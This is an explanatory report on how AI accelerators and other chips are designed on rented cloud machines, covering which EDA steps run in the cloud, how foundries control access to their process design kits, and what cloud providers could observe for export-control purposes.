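# Cloud-hosted chip design and what cloud providers can observe about accelerator development

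## How a chip is designed and who takes part

Chip design turns an idea of what a chip should do into a file that a factory can use to make it. Engineers describe, simulate, lay out and check the chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which needs a great deal of computing power. For decades, design companies ran this software on their own servers. Many now rent part of the computing capacity they need from cloud providers, which own and operate large data centers. The best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

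Some of the chips designed on rented computers are AI accelerators, which mainly do the arithmetic for training or running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful accelerators to China and some other countries, and a company that cannot buy them has a reason to design its own. To do so, it needs EDA software, a factory that will take its order, and thousands of processor cores, which it may well rent from a provider in another country.

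None of this is quick or cheap. Reinsch and Junusova (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describe teams of hundreds of engineers who work for several years on a single design. They give a projected cost of $725 million for designing one chip on the 2-nanometer process. (The nanometer figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer.)

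### From architecture to tape-out

Suppose a start-up wants to build an accelerator for data centers, with tens of billions of transistors. Reinsch and Junusova count more than 40 steps in the full design flow. *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups them into eleven stages, from the first specification to the file for the factory. Engineers go through many of these stages repeatedly, because a fault found late sends them back to an earlier one.

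The start-up's architects begin with the product requirements: which AI models the chip should run, how fast, and on how much electricity. They decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, and how data will travel between the two. To test their choices, they write a rough model of the chip in an ordinary programming language such as C++ and run sample workloads through it. This work produces a specification. The model leaves out nearly all of the circuit's detail, so a single run takes little computing power, but a team comparing thousands of variants can still occupy a cluster of servers.

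Other engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which looks like a computer program but describes what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Later steps turn this code into gates and wires. Writing RTL takes years of skilled labor but almost no computing.

The heavy computing starts with simulation. The simulator runs the RTL against thousands of small tests and records which tests passed and what every signal was doing when one failed. Each test is a separate job, so a team with a thousand machines can run a thousand tests at once. For this reason, *Characterizing and Optimizing EDA Flows for the Cloud* (Hosny and Reda, 2021) lists simulation among the jobs that benefit directly from the scale of a cloud. An AWS white paper (2025, first published in 2021) gives the example of a team that needs 100 servers with over 2,000 cores for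 a few weeks to simulate one important block of a chip at the level of individual gates. If "a few" means three, that is about a million core-hours. Wu and colleagues point out that test and verification also accompany every later stage.

Software simulation is far too slow to boot an operating system on a whole accelerator or run a real AI model on it. Engineers therefore use emulation, in which they load the design onto special hardware that behaves like the future chip and runs much faster than a simulator. The input is again the RTL, and the output is a record of how the chip behaves under real software. Ganpati, Tamura and Young (2026), in *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware-Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance*, describe Cadence's Palladium Z3 emulator, which runs on the company's own custom processors and takes designs of up to 48 billion gates, or about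 190 billion transistors at four transistors to a simple gate. Cadence credits the Palladium and a sister machine with a key role in verifying NVIDIA's Blackwell, an AI chip with 208 billion transistors, and NVIDIA confirms that its engineers used both. An emulator can also show how much power a design will draw. Cadence (2025) claims to have analyzed AI designs of a billion gates over billions of clock cycles within a few hours, with up to 97 percent accuracy, though these are a vendor's figures for its own product. Emulation requires an enormous amount of computation, nearly all of which runs on the emulator rather than on ordinary servers.

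Once the RTL is stable enough, a synthesis tool translates it into a netlist, the list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. The tool needs a library of the basic gates that the factory can make, and it also returns early estimates of speed and power. Extra processors help less here than in simulation. Hosny and Reda studied a small processor core on a 14-nanometer process and trained a model to predict how long each step would take on rented machines. For synthesis, the model predicts 6,100 seconds on one virtual processor and 3,352 seconds, more than half as long, on eight.

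Physical design comes next and turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Engineers first divide up the area of the chip. A placement tool then gives every gate a position, another tool builds the network that carries the clock signal, and a routing tool draws the metal wires. Placement and routing differ as computing jobs. In Hosny and Reda's model, routing the same small core speeds up about sixfold on eight virtual processors, from 10,461 seconds to 1,692, because the tool can route separate regions at the same time, while placement speeds up by a factor of 2.3. Placement also relies on the processor's vector instructions, which perform many calculations at once. When Hosny and Reda measured placement on one virtual processor, it missed the fast cache memory 45 percent of the time.

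Both jobs need a lot of memory. The companion guide from AWS (2025), which matches design steps to machine types, lists machines with 2 gibibytes of memory per core for gate-level simulation, but up to 61 gibibytes per core and nearly 4,000 in one machine for placement and routing. AWS now marks both of its documents as historical, and newer machines are available. The ranking of steps by memory use probably depends more on the tools than on the machines, so it should be less outdated than the model names.

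Static timing analysis checks whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick. The tool takes the layout and the electrical properties of its wires, and lists the paths that are too slow. This takes at most three minutes on Hosny and Reda's small core. For a full chip, AWS puts it in the same large-memory class as placement and routing.

Physical verification checks the chip's layout. A design rule check (DRC) compares the layout with the factory's geometric rules, such as the smallest permitted gap between two wires, and a layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) confirms that the layout matches the netlist. Both return lists of errors. Public figures for real data-center chips are rare, but a company press release in EEJournal (2019) reports that AMD ran one verification pass on its Vega20 in about 10 hours on Microsoft's cloud and scaled the software to 4,140 cores. Vega20 has 13.2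 billion transistors, and Blackwell has nearly sixteen times as many.

Sign-off is the last round of timing, power and layout checks that a design must pass before manufacture. Fixes at this stage are small and urgent, and each one means running checks again. AWS says rented computing capacity can cut sign-off verification from weeks to days. AWS sells that capacity, but the claim is plausible for a burst of work with a fixed deadline.

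The next step is tape-out, the release of the finished layout file to the factory. The file is usually in a format called GDSII, and sending it takes no more computing than any other large file transfer.

Hosny and Reda's optimizer finds a way to take their small example core through synthesis, placement, routing and timing analysis for 41 cents of rented computing. A real accelerator takes much more computing, because the start-up will repeat these steps many times for each block and then go through them for the whole chip.

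### The companies and what they hand over

The start-up is the design company. It is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays another company to make them, whereas Intel and Samsung have their own factories. A fabless company owns the RTL and decides who else sees which part of the design.

A chip design company gets its software tools and the licenses to run them from an electronic design automation (EDA) vendor. According to Reinsch and Junusova, three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold between 70 and 75 percent of the world market. A license server, either in the design company's building or in the cloud, checks out a license each time an engineer starts a tool.

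Every accelerator reuses some existing designs. The start-up will probably buy its memory controllers, the circuits that connect the chip to other chips, and perhaps a small processor to manage the rest. Suppliers call these ready-made circuit blocks IP (intellectual property), and the most famous supplier is the British company Arm. Suppliers deliver a block as RTL, a netlist or a finished layout, and the start-up fits it into its own design.

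A foundry manufactures chips designed by others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung run the leading ones. Long before tape-out, the foundry supplies the process design kit (PDK), its confidential files of rules and models for designing on one manufacturing process. It also works with the EDA vendors so that their tools can read the kit. Once the design is complete, the foundry receives the layout file and sends back the finished chips.

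A start-up without the staff for physical design can hire a contract design house. The start-up hands over RTL or a netlist, and the design house returns a layout or finished chips. TSMC's *Value Chain Alliance* page lists Alchip and GUC among the independent firms that offer this, with services from circuit blocks and physical design through to manufacture, assembly and testing. The design house may hold the account with the foundry or the cloud provider, which can make it hard to tell which start-up is behind the chip.

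The last participant is the cloud provider, which supplies processors, storage and network connections to any of the others. It does not write EDA software or manufacture anything for the start-up, but it works with companies that do. TSMC's *Cloud Alliance* brings cloud providers and EDA vendors together, and TSMC certifies particular tools for use in the cloud, including those for placement and routing, timing, power, DRC and LVS.

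### Three ways to rent

The start-up can rent anything from a bare machine to a finished application. The usual terms for these options come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards institute.

Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and controls the operating system and everything that runs on it. The start-up would rent 500 virtual machines, install Linux and its own licensed simulator on them, and delete them when the tests finish.

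In platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the servers and operating system, and the customer controls the programs it runs on them. The start-up's engineers might write their own program for sorting failed tests and deploy it on such a platform without choosing or maintaining a machine.

With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's application. An engineer opens a simulator in a web browser, uploads RTL and reads the results. The provider may be the EDA vendor, which may in turn rent its machines from a cloud provider. The cloud provider's customer is then the vendor, and the start-up may not appear in the cloud provider's accounts.

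### Export control, KYC and three questions

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to certain recipients, without a government license. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), BIS reportedly wrote to three major EDA companies in late May 2025. Cadence disclosed that it now needed a license to export EDA software and technology if a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. The requirement lasted less than six weeks. Sourceability's *Why the U.S. lifted its design ban and what it means* says the vendors confirmed on July 2, 2025 that it had ended, after a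 bargain over rare-earth minerals.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who its customer is and who ultimately owns or controls that customer (the beneficial owner). Banks have long had to follow such rules, which are mainly meant to hinder money laundering. Stricter versions also require the business to find out what the customer is doing.

When the start-up is a cloud provider's customer, three questions matter. The first is which design steps companies actually run on rented machines and which they keep on their own. The second is what the provider can see of that work. Mell and Grance treat metering as an essential feature of any cloud, so the provider always knows something about how its rented machines are used, even if it never opens a customer's files. The third is how a rule could use that knowledge, and whether it would be enough to distinguish an accelerator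 from any other large chip.

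## Which design steps run in rented data centers

Engineers say a company designs chips "in the cloud" whether it occasionally rents a few hundred extra machines for a weekend or owns no servers and may stay with a cloud provider for years.

### Four arrangements

The most common arrangement among large companies is overflow, which the industry calls hybrid cloud. The company keeps its own servers for everyday work and rents more when these are full. A scheduler, the program that assigns engineers' jobs to machines, sends a job to the cloud when the company's own servers have no room. The data the job needs must also be available there. *Hybrid Cloud for Chip Design* (Shah and Zhao, 2025) describes a Synopsys product that copies only the files a job needs, keeps them in the cloud for later jobs and sends the important results back. The chipmaker NXP uses AWS for overflow when demand peaks.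 According to *The cloud imperative for Semiconductor design workloads*, a 2021 report by the consultancy Accenture, this let NXP expand its total computing capacity by up to 50 percent a year.

A company can also run the whole flow in its own cloud account, without a server farm of its own. It then uses infrastructure as a service (IaaS) for every step, and its own staff administer the machines and the license server.

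In a vendor-hosted environment, the EDA vendor sets up the machines, the storage and its own tools, and the customer's engineers log in. Cadence sells this as its OnCloud Managed Cloud Service. Semiconductor Engineering's *IC Tool Vendors Eye Cloud-Native Future* describes many chip start-ups that work entirely in such environments and have never bought servers for EDA. Larger companies with hundreds of engineers usually prefer to run their own cloud accounts.

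Pay-per-use software is a form of software as a service (SaaS) in which the customer pays for the time a tool runs. DSim Cloud, a simulator from Metrics Design Automation, charges by the minute and needs no separate license. Using a thousand computers for one second costs the same as using one computer for a thousand seconds.

The usual division of roles is as follows, though contracts vary, above all for vendor-hosted environments.

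| Arrangement | Who holds the cloud account | Who administers the machines | Who holds the software license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | Design company | Design company | Design company |
| Whole flow in own account | Design company | Design company | Design company |
| Vendor-hosted environment | EDA vendor | EDA vendor | Design company, often as part of the package |
| Pay-per-use software | EDA vendor | EDA vendor | Nobody but the vendor; the customer pays for time |

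The "design company" here may be a contract design house. *EDA Market Primer*, an industry analysis (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), points out that such firms also hold EDA licenses on behalf of the large cloud companies whose chips they work on, so the license, like the account, may fail to identify the chip's owner.

Some arrangements look like cloud computing but involve no cloud provider. Accenture gives the example of a company that needs 20,000 servers, buys 15,000 and has the manufacturer install the other 5,000 on its premises. Those 5,000 stay switched off until a busy period, and the company pays for them by use. An internal compute farm like Intel's also involves no cloud provider, even if its owner calls it a private cloud. A company that rents floor space for its own servers (colocation) isn't using a cloud provider's machines either.

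### Step by step through the flow

Writing RTL takes almost no computing, so a shortage of servers is no reason to move it to the cloud, but a team may still move it to stay close to the data. Google's chip team first wrote its designs in an internal Google environment and sent some EDA jobs to Google Cloud. *Google chip design team benefits from move to Google Cloud* (Levy and Ayodele, 2023) reports that engineers had to wait while their work was transferred and kept two desktops open, one for the design and one for the results. The team then moved everything to Google Cloud.

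Simulation is usually the first step to move to rented data centers, because its many separate tests need little memory and the files they depend on are small enough to copy once. AWS advises new customers to begin with jobs that need little data from the company's own servers while they run. It also bills by the second, so running a hundred tests at once costs the same as running them one after another. In its example, running tests at once cuts the wait after an engineer changes the code from 30 minutes to 5. The demand for computing also lasts a long time. Vikram Bhatia of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that if a chip takes 18 months to develop, verification will probably run for at least 15 months.

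In formal verification, a tool tries to prove mathematically that a circuit can never break a given rule. Arm, which supplies ready-made circuit blocks, began doing this on AWS well after it had moved other verification there. Thornton's *AWS Graviton3 improves Cadence EDA tools performance for Arm* lists formal verification as the latest addition to the company's work on AWS.

Chip developers run most emulation outside rented data centers. Emulators need their own cooling and installation crews, and customers buy them as capital equipment. Kundojjala and colleagues give the example of a customer that writes off $50 million worth of Cadence's Palladium systems over five to seven years. They estimate that a flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation. Hourly rental is a poor fit for a machine in constant use for that long. Cadence's sales are consistent with this. In *14%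 Revenue Growth and ~45% Non-GAAP Operating Margin for 2025*, the company reports a record year for this hardware and more than 30 new customers, and credits demand from AI and large data-center companies. An accelerator developer can therefore rent thousands of servers and still run emulation, one of its largest computing jobs, on machines that the cloud provider does not own.

The gate library used for synthesis lists how fast each gate switches and how much power it draws at every relevant temperature and voltage. Producing these figures, called characterization, suits rented machines even better than RTL simulation does. Characterizing one library requires hundreds of millions to billions of small circuit simulations and takes days to weeks, according to *EDA In The Cloud Is Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, a Siemens article in Semiconductor Engineering. Arm's physical design group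 started doing this on AWS in 2017 and cut the time from months to weeks, according to SemiWiki (2021). A start-up would normally receive a finished library from its foundry or a supplier, so this large and very recognizable job may never appear in its own cloud account.

Synthesis, placement and routing do not split into thousands of independent jobs. Memory was once an obstacle for the layout steps, but cloud providers now rent machines with terabytes of it. The length of the jobs is a harder problem. Kundojjala and colleagues describe dozens of rounds of placement and routing over two to three months. The cheapest rented machines are spot instances, spare capacity that the provider sells at a large discount but can take back at short notice. An interruption could destroy days of work. Synopsys sells a tool called ChipSpot that predicts such interruptions and moves the running job to another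 machine. According to an AWS customer story, Arm runs layout-stage and other late jobs on spot instances for about 65 percent of their running time and saves about 40 percent.

Timing analysis comes in bursts near tape-out, and newer processes make the bursts bigger. A chip has to meet its timing requirements at many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, called corners. Kundojjala and colleagues count 5 to 7 corners for sign-off at 28 nanometers and 20 to 30 or more at 3 nanometers. Engineers can analyze several corners at once on separate large-memory machines. Bhatia gives an example in which timing analysis shrinks from eight weeks to five or six, which leaves time for further checks.

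Physical verification has the best-documented cloud runs. AWS and Siemens tested Siemens' Calibre tool on a complete 5-nanometer chip by Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design team. The design rule check had the best balance of speed and cost on 500 to 1,000 processor cores. Siemens recommends 16 gigabytes of memory per core for 5-nanometer chips, though the test runs peaked at less than half of that. The check that compares the layout with the netlist ran on one machine, and 256 gigabytes of memory would have been enough for it. At 3 nanometers, some rule checks spread over many more cores than others, so foundries have begun to split their rule files into parts that can run in parallel.

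The only obstacle Accenture's report names for physical design, physical verification and timing analysis is that engineers work on detailed drawings and cannot tolerate a delay on the screen. That seems too broad, because although engineers inspect errors on a screen, the check that finds those errors runs for hours unattended.

The objection is much stronger for analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages, such as those that send data at high speed from an accelerator to other chips. Engineers draw much of this circuitry by hand, so every mouse movement has to be sent to the remote machine and an updated image sent back. The simulations that follow can still run anywhere. Arm uses AWS to check how its circuits behave under manufacturing variation, and AWS says switching to Arm-based processors produced a 24 percent saving.

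### Peaks, licenses, files and secrecy

Demand for computing before tape-out is so uneven that renting can make sense even for a company with a large server farm. *Climbing Annapurna to the Clouds* (McLellan, 2020), a post on Cadence's blog, describes usage data from Astera Labs, a start-up that had moved all its design work to AWS. Its use peaked at tape-out and was 90 percent lower two months later. With its own servers, the company would have had too few at tape-out and paid for idle ones soon after. AMD has plenty of servers but had the same problem. *Calibre scales to 4000 nodes for faster sign off in the cloud* (Tech Design Forum, 2019) quotes AMD engineer James Robinson: "When you are in a tapeout crunch, where do you get 4000 cores?" Robinson told a conference in June 2019 that a physical verification run for a server processor had taken 17 hours and now took fewer than 8 on up to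 4,000 cloud cores.

Extra machines are no use without licenses to run the software on them. A company with licenses for 200 simultaneous simulations gains nothing from renting 1,000 machines for them. Traditional license keys are also hard to use in the cloud, because the vendor ties them to one machine's network address and cloud jobs move between machines. In 2021, Accenture found only interim solutions. Contracts have since become more flexible. Kundojjala and colleagues describe cloud contracts that charge by the compute-hour, and licenses that let a customer buy a pool of tokens any engineer can spend on any tool.

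Storage was a serious obstacle for the companies that moved early. EDA tools need a shared file system in which thousands of machines can read and write the same folders, but the cheapest cloud storage keeps files as separate objects. Providers now offer suitable file systems, but each design still requires huge libraries and the foundry's design kit, and produces even larger output files. Shah and Zhao estimate that copying all this to the cloud by hand takes several weeks. Cloud providers typically charge for taking data out but not for putting it in, which encourages companies to keep steps that share data in one place. When simulation, timing and layout all use the same files, moving one of them can lead a company to move the others.

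Fear of theft, however, discourages some companies from using the cloud. Cadence's Mahesh Turaga told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers still hesitate to put their most sensitive design data there. Bhatia said that start-ups worry less about break-ins than about a large competitor learning what their chip is for, and that this keeps certain projects off the cloud. Start-ups are also the companies most likely to own no servers, so a secretive accelerator start-up has reasons both to use the cloud and to avoid it. There is no good evidence on how often such start-ups choose one over the other.

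The largest companies also have a financial reason to use their own data centers. Bhatia, whose job is to sell cloud services, concedes that a company with hundreds of thousands of cores gets the same economies of scale as a cloud provider and pays less on its own machines. Such companies rent when they need a job finished in a week instead of a month.

### Companies that have moved

eSilicon, which designed chips and circuit blocks for other companies, made one of the earliest complete moves to the cloud. In April 2019, it announced that it would transfer all its design work to Google Cloud within the year (eSilicon, 2019). For about 18 months, it had designed circuit blocks mainly on Google's machines and complete chips on its own machines. *Cloud-Based Chip Design* (Gianfagna, 2022) describes the move without naming eSilicon, where Gianfagna ran marketing and IT. Parts of the design flow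 could need five to ten times the usual computing power, more than a fixed server farm could supply. His team solved problems with shared files, expensive fast storage, data transfer and screen delay one at a time. Then, one Friday afternoon, they switched all engineering work to Google data centers in Iowa and Singapore and shut down their own, and none of the engineers noticed. Slides by the IT contractor Wipro, hosted by Microsoft, put the move at more than 2 petabytes of data in over 10 billion files.

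Arm announced a more ambitious plan. In December 2020, AWS (2020) reported that Arm was moving the vast majority of its EDA work to the cloud and planned to cut its on-premises computing by 80 percent and its data-center space by at least 45 percent. Haas gives the same targets from Arm's side in *Arm Moves Production-Level EDA to the Cloud with the Help of AWS*. Neither company is a neutral source, since AWS builds its Graviton processors from Arm's designs and both wanted to show that EDA tools run well on those processors. Thornton's later post confirms that Arm kept moving design steps to the cloud, but does not confirm that it met the targets.

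Annapurna Labs, which designs Amazon's AI accelerators, Trainium and Inferentia, began in 2011 as an independent start-up with its own servers. According to SemiWiki, it first moved large batches of functional simulation to the cloud, then timing analysis and the extraction of wires' electrical properties as tape-out approached, and eventually the whole design flow. Annapurna gave up its server farms after Amazon bought it, and AWS now states that Annapurna relies exclusively on the AWS cloud.

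Levy and Ayodele report that Google's chip team also used Google Cloud to design the last two generations of the company's AI accelerator, the TPU, and a video chip for YouTube. By March 2023, the team's jobs ran on more than 250 clusters of machines in several regions, and the number of daily jobs had grown by 170 percent in a year. The team could get new specialized machines in a few days instead of six months.

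Amazon and Google show that a company can design a modern accelerator entirely on cloud machines. But each company used its own cloud, so neither had to guess an outside customer's purpose.

AMD's work on Microsoft's cloud is closer to that situation. EEJournal's *Mentor and AMD verify massive Radeon Instinct Vega20 IC design* (2019) reports that, besides the 10-hour run, AMD completed two passes on Vega20, the chip in its Radeon Instinct accelerators, in about 19 hours. The work used 69 virtual machines and TSMC's 7-nanometer rule files. AMD had already announced the Radeon Instinct cards in November 2018, so this was probably a demonstration on a finished design. In August 2020, Synopsys (2020) announced a similar run with its own tool on the chip in AMD's Radeon Pro VII graphics card. The chip has more than 13 billion transistors, and the check took less than nine hours on about 4,000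 cores. AMD used Azure for more than demonstrations. In Synopsys' *Cloud native EDA tools & pre-optimized hardware platforms*, AMD's Phil Steinke describes sending overflow work to the cloud as the company's strategy for chip design and verification. Under that strategy, Microsoft would host a changing part of the work on each chip and seldom all of it.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no independent figure for the share of chip design computing that runs in public clouds. The industry body SEMI reports revenue by product type and region. Its *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.1 Billion in Revenue* (2025) shows year-over-year growth of 8.6 percent for the second quarter of 2025, but sales figures do not show where customers run the software.

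A market-research report, *Cloud EDA Market by Service Model*, values the cloud EDA market at $7.12 billion in 2024 and forecasts $7.71 billion for 2025. At SEMI's quarterly rate, the 2025 figure would be more than a third of the industry's revenue. This share doesn't measure how much design work runs on rented machines, because the report includes private clouds, which may be in a company's own building, and counts spending on products and services rather than where the computing takes place.

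The remaining evidence is testimony, mostly from vendors. Semiconductor Engineering reports that most large chip companies use the cloud for overflow and that relatively few develop a significant part of their designs there. Shah and Zhao described a similar pattern in September 2025: large companies rent for peaks, mid-sized ones do more of their work off-premises, and start-ups often use rented machines for everything. They work for a company that sells cloud services and would gain from exaggerating adoption, so their statement that large companies still rent mainly for peaks is fairly credible. The claims about start-ups are harder to check, because cloud providers' customer stories include only companies that agreed to the publicity, and an accelerator start-up that wants to hide its plans will not agree.

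EDA software has traditionally run on ordinary processors, but vendors are adapting some of it to GPUs, the chips that also train most AI models. A GPU performs the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits simulating large analog circuits. Shah and Zhao claim speedups of 5 to 10 times for analog, mixed-signal and AI-driven work, but they don't name the designs they measured. They also argue that many design companies can afford or obtain GPUs only by renting them. Cadence and NVIDIA expanded their partnership on accelerated design tools in April 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Cadence Reports Q4, Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Results*. If these tools spread, more chip designers will rent the same kind of machine as companies that train AI models.

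The other change is that AI agents now write RTL and tests, start simulations and look for the cause of failures. In April 2026, Cadence announced that its ChipStack agent would run on Google Cloud with Google's Gemini model. It claimed productivity gains of up to tenfold, which is a vendor's upper limit for its own product. An increase in computing demand is more plausible, because an agent can try many more variants than an engineer would. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features raise a project's use of license tokens by a factor of three to five.

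Companies can still use agents without moving a design into the cloud. ChipStack also works with AI models on the customer's own premises, according to EMSNow's *Cadence Releases ChipStack AI Super Agent*. But companies used to have little reason to send anything outside when writing RTL, and an engineer who uses a hosted model now sends design code to the model's provider, even if every simulation runs on the company's own computers.

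## Foundry design kits and tape-out in the cloud

From synthesis onward, chip designers work with files that belong to the foundry. A start-up can rent a thousand machines in an afternoon, but it cannot lay out a chip for a TSMC process until TSMC gives it access to the process design kit (PDK).

### What a design kit contains

A PDK describes one manufacturing process to the EDA tools. Dagastine (2020), in an article for the foundry GlobalFoundries, lists the main contents:

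- Design rules give the geometric limits of the process, and come with scripts that check a layout against them.
- Device models describe how each transistor behaves electrically, so that engineers can simulate it.
- Parameterized cells are adjustable drawings of transistors and other devices. An engineer enters a width, for example, and the tool draws the shape.
- Recognition and extraction scripts let a tool find the transistors in a finished layout, rebuild the netlist from them and calculate the unwanted electrical effects of the wires.

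Designers also need the foundry's libraries of basic gates and memories, which may have separate terms. Muse, an American firm that arranges manufacturing at TSMC for smaller customers, needs one agreement to share the kit and the rule manuals and another to share the libraries.

Early kits held little more than design rules and device models, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Process Design Kit*. Foundries later added data on the effects of wires and the timing of ready-made gates. At 20 nanometers, they added checks for layers that the factory prints with several masks, the stencils that carry a layer's pattern. Dagastine reports that a kit can now take up hundreds of gigabytes in tens of thousands of files.

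Foundries keep these files secret because a competitor could learn from them how closely the factory can pack its wires and how fast its transistors switch. Kenneth Barnett of GlobalFoundries told Dagastine that the company's kits also contain its proprietary designs. A kit does not contain the factory's recipe, which includes its temperatures, chemicals and machine settings, so someone who steals a kit can design for the process but can't reproduce it.

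### How a customer gets one

TSMC decides who receives its kits, even when a customer applies through an intermediary. Europractice, a European service that gives universities and companies access to chip manufacturing, handles TSMC's kits through the Belgian research institute imec. A company first asks imec to obtain TSMC's approval, then signs a three-way confidentiality agreement with TSMC and imec. It can then get kits for processes down to 5 nanometers. Muse also uses a three-way agreement, so TSMC knows the name of every customer that receives its kit this way.

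The intermediaries describe this procedure but not the criteria TSMC applies. One public condition is that Europractice customers can get the full layouts of the standard gates only if they have a firm plan to tape out. TSMC can take up to three months to review the request.

Newer processes come with stricter conditions. Muse's *TSMC University FinFET Program* describes those for universities. Each person must sign an acknowledgement before seeing TSMC's files. A university can install the 16-nanometer kit on its ordinary servers if only authorized people can reach it. The 7-nanometer kit must be on a system with no connection to the rest of the university's network, and researchers can use it only from one room with identity checks at the door and audiovisual monitoring.

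Companies can download files from TSMC's own portal, TSMC-Online, which holds more than 12,000 technical documents. TSMC labels, classifies and tracks these documents and controls their encryption.

### Open kits

Some kits are free for anyone to download. The best known is SKY130, from the American foundry SkyWater. According to SkyWater's *S8 Process Design Kit*, Cypress Semiconductor developed the underlying process, a mature mix of 180- and 130-nanometer technology, and used it for many products. SKY130 is the default kit in LibreLane, an open-source design flow.

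A kit for an older process can still be restricted. TSMC also has a 130-nanometer process, and CMC's *Design Kit* requires every university researcher who wants that kit to sign a confidentiality statement. Some open kits cannot be used to make chips. ASAP7, developed by Arizona State University and Arm's research group, imitates a 7-nanometer process, but SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs* warns that no factory can make the resulting designs.

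| Kit | Who can get it | Can a factory make the design? |
|---|---|---|
| SkyWater SKY130 (130 nm) | Anyone | Yes |
| ASAP7 (imitates 7 nm) | Anyone | No |
| TSMC classroom kit (16 nm) | Universities that sign TSMC's agreement | No |
| TSMC 130 nm | Researchers who sign a confidentiality statement | Yes |
| TSMC 7 nm | Customers that TSMC approves | Yes |

An accelerator start-up could rent machines, load ASAP7 and spend months comparing layouts without a foundry's permission. It would learn roughly how large and fast its chip might be. To manufacture the chip on a modern process, it would have to apply for a confidential kit and redo the physical design with it.

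### Inside a design chamber

Universities protect the 7-nanometer kit with a locked room and a separate network. The equivalent in a rented data center is a design chamber, a closed cloud environment that holds the tools, the kit and the design, and controls how files enter and leave. AWS has published the architecture of a chamber that TSMC and Siemens used to certify Siemens' tools for TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometer processes, N3 and N2.

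The chamber has three subnets (separate sections of a network). TSMC staff bring in the kit through one, Siemens' engineers connect through another, which AWS calls the DMZ (demilitarized zone), and the tools run in the third. AWS states who uses the two entrances but not who administers the servers inside, so for those servers the last column below is partly inferred from what each one does.

| Component | What it does | Who can enter |
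|---|---|---|
| File transfer subnet | Takes in the kit, layouts and other project files from TSMC's own servers | TSMC staff |
| DMZ | Connects outside engineers over an encrypted link | Siemens product engineers |
| Scheduler | Queues jobs and assigns them to machines | Siemens engineers, to submit jobs |
| Directory service | Holds user accounts and permissions | Administrators |
| License server | Issues licenses for Siemens' tools | Administrators; the tools contact it automatically |
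| Compute nodes | Run the tools, in numbers that rise and fall with demand | Siemens engineers, through jobs and remote desktops |
| File systems | Hold the kit, test data and results | Siemens engineers, within their permissions |

AWS owns the machines, but a network filter blocks every connection, in or out, that TSMC hasn't explicitly allowed. Users need more than a password to log in. The chamber also logs network connections and changes to its machines, and suspicious activity triggers an alert.

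Every file that enters or leaves first goes into a temporary storage area, where software scans it for malware and other security threats, and only a file that passes moves on. AWS presents this quarantine as part of the protection against leaks of the kit, but a malware scan would probably not stop an authorized engineer from taking out a clean copy of a rule file. That risk has to be managed through permissions and logs. Microsoft handled it more directly in its chamber product. *Export data from Azure Modeling and Simulation Workbench* describes a "two-key" rule, under which the chamber's administrator and the owner of the whole workbench must both approve an export.

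To certify the tools, the companies ran seven sign-off flows twice, once in TSMC's own secure environment and once on AWS, with the same tool versions and rules. Some tests spread a full chip over many machines, while others ran thousands of small jobs. The results were identical. No customer was designing a product there, so the published architecture includes no way for a design company's engineers to log in. In a commercial chamber, those engineers would be the main users, and their RTL and layouts would be on the same file systems as TSMC's kit.

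Siemens' engineers would then be outsiders who need access to fix a problem with a tool. For such cases, AWS's *Securing engineering collaboration with third parties* recommends a second, temporary chamber. The design company copies its main environment with only the data and tools the job requires, cuts off the copy's internet access and creates accounts for the outsiders. It deletes the chamber when the work is done.

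### TSMC's Virtual Design Environment

AWS labels the inner part of its chamber "Virtual Design Environment", after a program that TSMC launched on October 3, 2018 (TSMC, 2018). The program combined TSMC's design kits, basic libraries and recommended design flows with rented machines. TSMC's partners, AWS, Microsoft Azure, Cadence and Synopsys, became the first members of its Cloud Alliance.

Cadence and Synopsys ran what TSMC called the storefronts. As in other vendor-hosted arrangements, they set up each customer's environment and answered its first support questions.

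The first complete chip to tape out from the environment was the Freedom Unleashed 540, from the American company SiFive. It is a 64-bit multicore processor that runs Linux and uses the open instruction set RISC-V. SiFive's engineers in the United States and India did the physical design in a Cadence environment on Microsoft's machines. In an announcement by Cadence (2018), Microsoft's Kushagra Vaid said the project showed that the environment could support teams from several companies and regions.

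The SiFive case is weak evidence of what a cloud provider can find out. Microsoft knew what the chip was because it had joined the project and helped publicize it. Under an ordinary vendor-hosted contract, Microsoft might never learn the designer's name.

By launch, Synopsys had also used more than 1,000 processor cores on AWS to tape out a circuit for fast chip-to-chip connections on TSMC's 7-nanometer process.

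The next April, TSMC (2019) announced that Mentor, now part of Siemens EDA, had joined the alliance after meeting TSMC's standards for protecting confidential designs in the cloud. Mentor, Microsoft and TSMC had verified a 5-nanometer test chip in less than four hours. TSMC was also using the cloud to prepare memories and gate libraries for its 5-nanometer process. In May, Synopsys (2019) announced that its version of the environment was available on Google Cloud. TSMC had certified Google's security and performance after running a 7-nanometer reference design through Synopsys' tools there.

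TSMC now aims the Virtual Design Environment at customers who are new to the cloud. It certified the Synopsys and Cadence tools on Google Cloud, and the Siemens and Ansys tools on AWS. Customers aren't necessarily limited to these pairings, since TSMC also offers instructions for running Siemens' rule checker on Azure.

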